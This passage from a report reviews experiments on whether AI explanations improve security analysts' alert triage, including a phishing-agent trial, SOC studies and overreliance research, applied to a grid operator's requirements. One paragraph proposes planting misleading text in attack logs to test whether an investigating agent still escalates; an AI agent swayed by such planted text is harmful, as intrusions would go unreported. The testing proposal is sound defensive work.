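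**Different detail (A7).** A tester can check A7 by logging in under each role and comparing what appears with the approved list. Someone has to keep that list up to date, and an analyst with an unusual alert may not see the detail needed to resolve it. The company could allow emergency access, but if analysts use it every night, the restriction protects little.

**Access control and logging (A8).** Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data, with restricted access, encryption, audit logs and limits on how long a company keeps them. An access log helps only if someone reads it, and it adds another record of what staff do. Deleting reports early conflicts with A4, which requires the company to keep the inputs needed to reproduce each score. The company could delete analysts' exported copies and keep the original inputs under tighter control.

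**Delayed disclosure (A9)** keeps the reasons from an intruder who has taken over the account, but a technician suspended by mistake has to wait for them too. The 30-day limit stops the company from leaving a case open to avoid explaining it, but may force disclosure while an intruder is still active. If the supplier keeps a weakness in System A secret until it has a fix, every other customer stays exposed without knowing it.

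**Security testing (A10)** compares the same attackers with and without explanations, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend for measuring leakage. They cite a study by Ezzeddine and colleagues in which adding counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of a membership attack by 19 percentage points, from 58% to 77%.

Suppose testers run 1,000 staged attacks against a copy of System A without explanations and another 1,000 with them. In the first group 20% escape detection, and in the second 22%. The difference is two points, but its 95% confidence interval is

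$$0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{1{,}000}}$$

or about −1.6 to 5.6 points. The true difference could therefore be above the limit of five. If the rates stayed the same, the testers would need about 1,420 attacks in each group to rule that out. This is expensive, and the company would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier changed the detector or its explanations.

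A10 doesn't cover manipulated explanations, so the testers should also plant misleading text in the logs of staged attacks and check that the agent still escalates the attacks. The supplier could avoid the problem by keeping all text written by outsiders away from the agent, but the agent would lose evidence, because the files an intruder requests often show what the intruder wants.

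## Experiments on whether explanations improve security decisions

Requirement A3 concerns the people who use System A, while staged attacks test the system itself. The requirement calls for a trial comparing analysts who see the cited log records with analysts who see only a score. None of the studies below made exactly that comparison, but several came close enough to help the grid operator plan the trial.

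### What analysts can do without AI

Judging whether explanations help analysts requires knowing how well analysts do without them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC that monitors both industrial controllers and office systems. The six test cases were based on alarms that the SOC's own tools had raised some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and access rights, and no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

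They got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%. Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored 67%.

The analysts' explanations were much less accurate than their verdicts. They gave explanations for 57 of the 60 correct verdicts, and only 22 of those explanations (39%) identified the true cause. In one case, traffic from software developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarms false, but only one could say why, and some admitted that the activity had just felt normal. They did best on a scheduled security scan, where the company's equipment database identified the scanner. All 12 got that verdict right, and eight gave the cause.

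Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the equipment database. The three best performers had looked at several log fields and checked them against the database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One of the weakest performers was very confident and finished in 18 minutes.

The 39% partly measures how well analysts write under time pressure. The graders rejected answers that were vague, such as "this is suspicious", or that only repeated the name of the alarm, and Moosmann and colleagues accept that some analysts may have known the cause but described it badly. The study also covers only one SOC and six hand-picked cases. Still, it used real alarms from the analysts' own network, which is rare in this kind of research.

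For A3, the company therefore needs hard alerts. If analysts already get 83% of verdicts right, an explanation can add at most 17 percentage points, and far less on alerts like the scheduled scan, which every analyst judged correctly. A trial that only counts verdicts would also miss part of an explanation's value. An analyst who closes an alert correctly but writes only "looks normal" leaves nothing useful for the next shift or for an inquiry. Showing three relevant log records beside the alert might fix that without changing any verdict.

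### Microsoft's randomised trial

The strongest experiment concerns phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Large companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and analysts then have to sort through the reports, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that does this sorting and writes a short explanation of each verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, whom he assigned at random to three groups:

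| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Same as Blind | Its verdicts, its explanations and figures on how often it is right |

Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Those who took part in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy, and a correct verdict on a malicious email counted four times as much as one on a harmless email.

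The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react to them. In every queue, the agent's verdict was wrong for one malicious email and one harmless one, and each wrong verdict came with a plausible explanation. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got an explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

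**Speed.** Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this figure by counting only the time analysts spent on emails the agent didn't classify as harmless, because the product normally closes the harmless ones itself. With a less accurate agent and a higher proportion of malicious emails, the factor was 3.1.

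Bono ran the same calculation for the Blind group, whose members did not know that an AI was involved, and compared the results. Having fewer emails to read accounted for 78% to 87% of the gain, depending on the assumptions, and the remaining 13% to 22% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The explanations' share of that remainder can't be determined, because no group saw the verdicts without them. The verdict was on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate text file among the email's other files, so an analyst could easily have used the verdict without ever opening the explanation.

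The trial's most important result for A3 comes from the cases where the agent was wrong. The control group did not see the agent's verdicts, so its figures measure how often analysts reached the same answer as the agent on their own.

| The agent's verdict | Aware analysts who agreed | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
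| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The agent's help made analysts considerably better at clearing harmless emails, but far more likely to miss an attack that the agent had missed. Of 20 such attacks, the Aware analysts would catch about 11 and the control group about 17.

Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the percentages in the last row correspond to 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

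$$0.46 - 0.17 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{56} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{52}}$$

or roughly 12 to 46 percentage points. The harm could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The order of the emails may explain part of this result. For the Aware analysts, the planted miss always came after the first five emails, in a long run of harmless ones, when they may have stopped expecting attacks. The control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its error rate would show how much the order mattered, but Bono reports these errors only for the other two groups.

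The planted explanations were also designed not to reveal that they were wrong. When a real agent misses an attack, its explanation might contain an error that an alert analyst would recognise. But a language model can also produce a fluent, mistaken explanation on its own, so the test isn't obviously unfair.

### What to do about the attacks an agent misses

Bono argues that analysts did not accept the agent's verdicts without scrutiny. They spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, and they were not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict. Since the analysts mostly agreed with the agent's "harmless" verdicts anyway, he concludes it makes sense for the agent to close those emails without a human check.

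That saves a lot of time, but it means nobody catches the 20 attacks the agent misses. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict and its explanation would still have caught about 11. How much this matters depends on how often the agent is wrong. According to Bono, the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements, so it misses about one malicious email in five. Assuming that accuracy, the agent and analysts together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap shrank to four points and was not statistically significant. With a perfect agent, the agent and analysts together caught 88%.

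An agent of realistic accuracy saved a lot of time but did not clearly catch more attacks. Microsoft ran the trial and sells the product, which is a reason to be cautious about the headline figure. The result on missed attacks is less favorable to the product, although Bono uses it to support a feature the product already has.

The grid operator could reach a different conclusion, since an intruder in a substation is more dangerous than most phishing emails. Suppose System A's investigating agent dismisses 900 alerts a day and is wrong about 20 of them. Analysts could recheck 40 of the 900, chosen at random, without seeing the agent's verdict or its reasons. At five minutes each, this would take just over three hours. They would catch only about one missed attack a day, but within a few weeks the company would have a good estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

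To learn whether the explanations themselves help or harm, someone would have to add a group that sees only verdicts. Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose 46% of analysts miss the planted attack when they see only the verdict, and a good explanation would cut this to 36%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.36 \times 0.64)}{0.10^2} \approx 375$$

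analysts, if each of them sees one planted miss. Planting several misses per person would reduce the number, but analysts who catch two or three would probably start to doubt every verdict, and the trial would no longer resemble an ordinary shift.

### Explanations that made little difference

In the domain-blocking experiment by Roch and colleagues, the explanations lowered trust and didn't improve performance. But they didn't make the work feel more demanding, even though one of the main arguments against explanations is that they will overload people.

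The participants' comments suggest why they trusted the AI less. They had their own criteria for a malicious domain, and seeing how the AI separated malicious domains from benign ones may have made some cases look more ambiguous. For example, if the AI blocks a domain mainly because someone registered it last week, an analyst who knows that new businesses register domains every day may start to question the AI's other verdicts.

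Lower trust helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, and the two effects can cancel out in an overall score. A3 therefore counts missed attacks and time on false alerts separately. The lack of improvement doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Even if Roch and colleagues had split their 139 participants into just two equal groups, a difference would have had to be at least about half a standard deviation for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller benefit could still be valuable to a SOC that handles 1,000 alerts a day.

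**A live deployment at Sandia.** *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) found that analysts at work have other options besides looking at explanations, unlike laboratory participants, who have little else to do. The study took place at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, where an AI classifier checked documents for malicious code. The researchers added a chart, based on SHAP values, of the ten inputs that had most influenced each verdict. They then used the system's logs to see what a team of 11 analysts did with it, without interrupting their work to ask questions.

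Analysts rarely opened the new chart. The team escalated 17 alerts for deeper investigation during the study. Analysts opened an older explanation display for 2 of the 9 alerts escalated before the new chart became available, and opened the new chart for 2 of the 8 escalated afterwards.

Part of the reason was that the classifier's verdict appeared in the analysts' main system, while the chart was in a menu in another program. Some analysts also missed the researchers' day of training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to think that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. The classifier was one of several detection tools that often contradicted one another, and analysts could usually resolve a disagreement faster by opening and inspecting the suspicious document than by working out why one tool had reached its verdict.

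The paper also reports that the chart did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the evidence for this is very weak. The logs record whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. The analysis also excludes about 2,800 alerts that the team did not escalate, so it would miss any help the chart gave in dismissing false alarms. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), an earlier paper on the same deployment, nevertheless states that the tools increased trust. The later paper says only that the tools were intended to increase it.

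The chart did interest the people who maintained the classifier. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of these maintainers, who look for wrong predictions, work out what happened and decide which examples to add to the training data. They therefore have a reason to care how the model reached a verdict. Even they found the chart incomplete, because they wanted to know how confident the model was and the ten inputs shown were too few to judge a prediction that depended on many more.

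In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, added explanations to a tool that helps analysts test software. The tool's model judged whether files of program code contained machine learning. The researchers used both SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that had influenced the verdict, hoping that two methods would be more reliable than one.

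SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the verdict while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it, which confused users. Some users also expected the explanations to correct the model's mistakes automatically. This misunderstanding could be dangerous in a SOC, because an analyst who expects this has no reason to report a mistake.

However, one user asked whether the model should be relying on words like "def" and "print". These words are common in all kinds of Python programs, so they are weak evidence of whether a program uses machine learning. It was a good question, and the user could ask it only because of the highlighting. Suh and colleagues did not formally evaluate the explanations, and their account is based on demonstrations to users and managers. In their account, as in Sandia's experience, the explanations were more useful for questioning the model than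 for daily work.

### Studies that found an improvement

The best result for beginners comes from *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant that selects the information most relevant to an alert, such as packet counts or the content of a message. The assistant learned what to select by imitating simulated analysts. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend a verdict.

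Thirteen people took part, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts with all the available information, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with the option of switching between the two.

| | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

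The participants were faster and more accurate with the selection, which is better than A3 requires. But each percentage is based on only 52 verdicts, from 13 people judging four alerts, so the improvement was from 34 correct verdicts to 45. Seven of the 11 extra correct verdicts came from one kind of alert, a false positive that was hard for the AI itself to classify. Nobody judged it correctly with all the information, but seven of the 13 did with the selection.

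It is also doubtful whether explanations caused the improvement. Participants apparently saw SHAP explanations in all three conditions, since Singh and colleagues asked them each time how far they trusted the explanations. The amount of information changed between conditions. If all three did include explanations, the study supports showing people less information and presenting it well. This fits Moosmann and colleagues' observation that analysts couldn't find facts that were in front of them.

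The third column is harder to interpret. The whole gain disappeared when people had the option to see everything, perhaps because they could not decide what to believe when the two views differed. But everyone did this part last, after an hour or more of unfamiliar work, so tiredness may have contributed. Experienced analysts might also make better use of the extra information. Thirteen people are too few for the company to conclude that analysts do better without access to their logs.

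**Comparing styles of explanation.** Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked which style of explanation works best. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles. Every alert included an AI recommendation.

| Style | Correct verdicts | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
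| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual ("if this address were not on a threat list…") | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is large, and the best style took less than a second of extra time. The difference between the two best styles was not statistically significant. Participants praised the counterfactuals for letting them test the AI's logic against their own, but found them the most tiring. They read the prose quickly, and some less experienced participants accepted it uncritically.

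Because every participant saw an explanation, the experiment can't show that any of these styles beats a verdict with no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. If they were nearly always right, the most persuasive style would produce the most correct verdicts, but it might also do the most damage when the AI was wrong. The measure of "trust calibration" doesn't settle this, because it is a questionnaire score for trust and doesn't show whether trust was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong.

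Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting advice as preliminary. The participants also spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while System A's analysts have about five minutes and can phone the technician.

Small differences in presentation seem to affect how much people trust the AI. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), which describes simulated alert triage, reports that the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed people towards relying on the AI too much or persistently doubting it. A3 should therefore apply to the exact wording analysts will see.

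*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), a test of a tool called PhishXplain, reports the largest improvement among ordinary users. When a browser detects a phishing website, it usually warns only that the site may be deceptive. PhishXplain lists what is suspicious about the site, such as a misspelt address or an unrealistic offer, and marks it on a screenshot.

The researchers recruited 150 people online. Half saw PhishXplain's warnings for four phishing sites, and half saw general warnings for the same four. Everyone then judged eight new sites, four of them malicious, without warnings. The people who had seen explanations judged an average of 6.44 sites correctly, compared with 5.16 for the others. They recognised 87% of the phishing sites, compared with 60% for the others.

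With the explanations, participants judged legitimate sites correctly 74% of the time, compared with 65% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.055$). There is no sign that the explanations made people suspicious of every site. Participants who knew the least about security improved the most, from 5.0 correct answers to 6.8, while the most knowledgeable did about equally well with either kind of warning.

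This is good evidence that explanations can teach people what to look for. However, the researchers chose the new phishing sites because they shared features with the ones in the warnings, so the test covered what the warnings had taught. Real attackers can stop using misspelt addresses once enough people look for them. The participants also judged the new sites only minutes after seeing the warnings.

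The experiment did not test how people respond to a wrong explanation, because all four sites with warnings were malicious. In a separate check of 500 warnings from the tool, the researchers judged 96% of the listed features to be accurate, so errors should be uncommon. By contrast, 91% of System A's alerts are false, so most of its explanations will accompany a false alarm.

PhishXplain's result is probably most relevant to training new analysts. If beginners learn from the cited log records what a stolen account looks like, they may still benefit after the explanations are removed, and may even recognize attacks that System A misses. A trial that only compares decisions made with an explanation on the screen would not detect this, so the company could add a final round in which both groups judge alerts with only a score.

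### A procedure instead of an explanation

Help unrelated to the model may also improve analysts' decisions. Kersten and colleagues (2023) gave ten SOC analysts a structured procedure for investigating alerts, without any AI explanation, and the analysts' assessments improved.

This makes procedures a serious alternative to the supplier's explanations. At the grid operator, a rule to phone the technician before suspending the account would have prevented the mistake over alert 412, whereas a more accurate explanation of the model's score would not have. A procedure is also cheap, works with every detection tool and doesn't need testing for fidelity.

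Somebody has to write a procedure for each type of alert, and procedures will help least with an attack that nobody expected. Their benefits may also depend on how analysts worked before. In a later exercise by Kersten's group, which Moosmann and colleagues describe, four analysts each examined ten alerts with the help of a tool for putting alerts in context. They got 36 of 40 (90%) right, slightly better than the 83% in Moosmann and colleagues' own study. But the alerts were different and the analysts took a median of ten minutes over each, so the difference is weak evidence about the tool.

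A3 compares the cited records with a bare score, which is a weak baseline. The company should add a third group of analysts who get the score and a one-page procedure. If they do as well as the analysts with the records, System A's explanations may still be useful to its developers and in inquiries, but the company could no longer justify them as a way of improving triage. A fourth group with both the records and the procedure would show whether the two work better together.

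### The studies compared

The table includes the study of analysts working without AI and the study of a procedure because both help in judging the other studies. None of the participants was a control-room engineer deciding whom to disconnect, so the company would need to run its own simulator trial before relying on any of these results for System B.

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
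|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 SOC analysts | Judge and explain six real cases | None, and no AI | 83% of verdicts right, 39% of explanations | One SOC, hand-picked cases |
| Bono | 167 security analysts | Sort reported emails | Verdicts and explanations, hidden sorting, or no AI | Much faster, but missed 46% of the agent's misses against 17% | No group saw verdicts without explanations |
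| Roch and colleagues | 139 people with security knowledge | Block malicious domains | With or without explanations | No better performance, lower trust, no added workload | One task, and a small benefit could go undetected |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 11 analysts at work | Investigate suspicious documents | Before and after a new explanation chart | Little use, no visible gain | 17 escalated alerts, no measure of correct decisions |
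| Suh and colleagues | Analysts and managers at demonstrations | Check a model's verdicts on program code | SHAP and LIME side by side | Confusion, but also good questions about the model | No formal evaluation |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, 12 new to intrusion detection systems | Classify network alerts | Selected or full information | 86.5% right against 65.4% | Explanations probably present in both |
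| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Judge simulated alerts | Four styles of explanation | 65% to 82% right, depending on style | No group without explanations |
| *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* | 150 members of the public | Recognise phishing sites | Earlier warnings with or without reasons | 6.44 of 8 right against 5.16 | New sites shared the features taught |
| Kersten and colleagues (2023) | 10 SOC analysts | Investigate alerts | A structured procedure | Better assessments | Not a test of AI explanations |

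## Why explanations help in some tasks and cause overreliance in others

Experiments in other fields disagree about explanations as much as the security studies do. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a study of explainable AI (XAI), Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles that measured how many classification decisions people got right. Haag compared people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no AI, and with people who saw only the prediction.

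The tasks varied, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose analysts judge 80% of alerts correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardised mean difference of 0.5 would correspond to an improvement to 85%.

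People using AI with explanations performed better than people without AI by 0.52, or about five points in this example. They performed better than people using AI without explanations by only 0.09, or about one point, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, so studies with a few dozen participants were likely to produce conflicting results.

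Even a gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning weaknesses that could distort the result, such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

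The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples of similar cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals lowered the result by 0.02, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Single studies can still find a difference. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to judge loan applications and found that counterfactuals improved accuracy, while feature attributions did not. A supplier who claims that research favours one type of explanation is probably relying on a study like this.

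### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score combines two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong AI output (overreliance) and rejecting a right one. Suppose System A's investigating agent judges 100 alerts and gets 90 right, and adding explanations leads analysts to accept five more right verdicts and three more wrong ones. The analysts' accuracy rises by two points, but if all three wrong verdicts marked attacks as harmless, three more attacks get through.

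Haag's results also exclude decision time, workload and what people learn for later. They cover choices between fixed answers, so they don't apply directly to System B, which ranks 62 lines. They also don't measure whether an explanation helps a developer find a fault or helps investigators reconstruct a decision.

There are also some exceptions to the average. When Haag removed five unusual results from the comparison with AI alone, the rest were fairly consistent. Explanations usually make little difference to accuracy but occasionally matter a lot, so a company choosing a design needs to know when they matter.

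### The cost of checking

Some researchers blame overreliance on a bias in human thinking, in which the mere presence of an explanation makes an answer more believable. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people instead weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, often without being aware of it. In simplified form, a person checks when

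$$p \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that checking will reveal a mistake, $L$ is the harm the mistake would do to that person, and $c$ is the time and effort needed to check. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes mistakes easier to find, which lowers $c$ or raises $p$. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well accept the answer or ignore the AI.

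Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people recruited online. Each participant decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy alone. The standard explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
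|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones |
| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the mistake was | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer |
| Payment for a correct answer | Overreliance was lower at 50 cents than at one cent |
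| Value people put on the explanation | They valued it more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to read |

The written directions contained the same path as the highlighting, so the information alone was not enough to reduce overreliance. The payment result also counts against the idea that overreliance is an unavoidable bias. The experiments are good evidence that people will check when checking is easy. But anyone who followed the path in these mazes was certain to find the mistake, whereas real explanations often don't reveal the error.

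When System A's agent dismisses a login like the one behind alert 412 as harmless, a table of feature attributions doesn't help the analyst quickly find out who was at the keyboard, so the checking time $c$ stays at about five minutes. If the agent instead gives "the technician is on call" as its reason and links to the rota, the analyst can check that in 30 seconds.

In the earlier example, the agent was wrong about 20 of its 900 daily dismissals, or one in 45. If each check takes five minutes, an analyst needs an average of 225 minutes to find each mistake. If each check takes 30 seconds, that falls to about 23 minutes, provided the quick check catches the mistake.

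That condition is easy to overlook. If an intruder has stolen the password of a technician who is on call, the rota will match the agent's reason and the analyst will close the alert. Checking the rota has a low $c$, but its $p$ is close to zero for this kind of attack. A useful explanation points to evidence that would look different if the verdict were wrong, which here might be the technician's answer to a phone call or whether the company issued the device that logged in.

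The account also suggests that the company and the analyst will disagree about how much checking is enough. The company could lose a substation if an intruder is missed, but wrongly closing one alert rarely has consequences for the analyst, who has forty others waiting. Managers could raise $L$ by punishing mistakes, but analysts would then have a reason to escalate everything, so making the check easier is a better option.

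### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser et al., 2024), which reports two randomised experiments where experts did a version of their own job. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions.

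All participants saw the same AI score, from 0 to 100, for each image. About half also saw a heatmap colouring the areas that had most influenced it. Balanced accuracy is the average of participants' success rates on faulty images and on normal ones.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
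| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

As advocates of explainable AI would hope, factory workers who saw heatmaps were more likely than those who didn't to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. They spent about five seconds on each image, no longer than the other workers.

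The radiologists' accuracy improved with heatmaps as well, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, as the last row of the table shows. They were more accurate overall because they also rejected fewer correct outputs, and the AI was usually correct.

The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so one misleading heatmap could have considerably shifted either figure for overruled mistakes. The difference for the radiologists could be due to chance, and the factory result covers few of the ways an AI can go wrong.

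The factory result fits well with the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's output easier to check. The heatmap directed workers to one spot on the board, and the screen also showed a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so a missing component was obvious. The radiologists had no such picture, and a shadow that misled the AI may still look like a lesion even on close inspection. This would explain why heatmaps exposed the AI's mistakes in the factory but not in radiology, though Senoner and colleagues did not test it.

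System A could imitate the factory's screen by showing the account's last 20 logins next to the flagged one, so that the analyst can quickly see what is unusual. This would probably work less well than it does for circuit boards, because a technician's normal behaviour varies much more than a board's layout, and an intruder can copy that behaviour.

### When the explanation contains new facts

A text explanation can also help by telling people something they didn't know. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge whether eight news items were true. Participants saw a simulated AI's rating of each item, and two of the ratings were badly wrong. Some participants saw only the rating, while others also saw highlighted passages or a short written explanation.

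The online workers judged 73% of items correctly on their own and 82% with the AI. They did best with the written explanations, which brought them close to the journalists. The journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with the AI, and the type of explanation did not affect their performance.

People wrote these explanations, partly from professional fact-checkers' work, so the explanations could include facts that weren't in the article. A journalist may already know those facts or know how to find them. Similarly, a note explaining what a tunnelling service is might help a new analyst in a SOC, but an experienced colleague would skip it.

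But only eight to ten journalists saw each version, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation and could easily have missed a useful benefit for experts. The explanations also made the online workers trust the AI more, and these workers followed its two wrong ratings more often than the journalists did.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how a language model's explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement about whether the AI was right.

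Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different language model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
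|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table only partly supports this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. They define "false trust" as the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation.

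The evidence for two-sided arguments is also weaker than it looks. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 6.

Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet the argument was written by a different model, which had no part in producing the answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong. Analysts surveyed about whether System A's notes are helpful could therefore give high ratings to notes that mislead them.

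Calculated explanations can also persuade people, at least in theory. In another 2026 experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the AI's estimates. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback on their answers.

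Over 12 cars, participants abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one about once on average, but followed the AI to correct their own mistake only 0.6 times. Those who found the AI transparent tended to consider it more competent and to give it more responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes of mind. With these attitudes held constant, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer such changes. Matschak and colleagues therefore describe two opposing effects.

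This is a plausible explanation of why results vary so much, but the experiment does not prove it. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the SHAP explanations but measured attitudes in a survey after the task, so people may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it. The direct link between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was a correlation of only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Roch and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust in their domain-blocking experiment, so explanations don't always make an AI seem more competent.

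### Remedies and their evidence

The AI Act's duty to keep operators aware of automation bias does not specify how to reduce it. The most obvious remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong AI answers but also fewer right ones. Cau and Spano warn that when people improve after answering first, they may simply be moving closer to the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

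Matschak and colleagues list this remedy among their proposed safeguards, but their participants had made an initial judgement and still gave up correct answers. For System A, the remedy would also remove most of the time saved, since the analyst would have to investigate every alert before seeing the verdict. The company could reserve it for decisions that are harmful to get wrong, such as suspending an account. Recording the first judgement at least lets the company measure how often the AI changes an analyst's mind for the worse.

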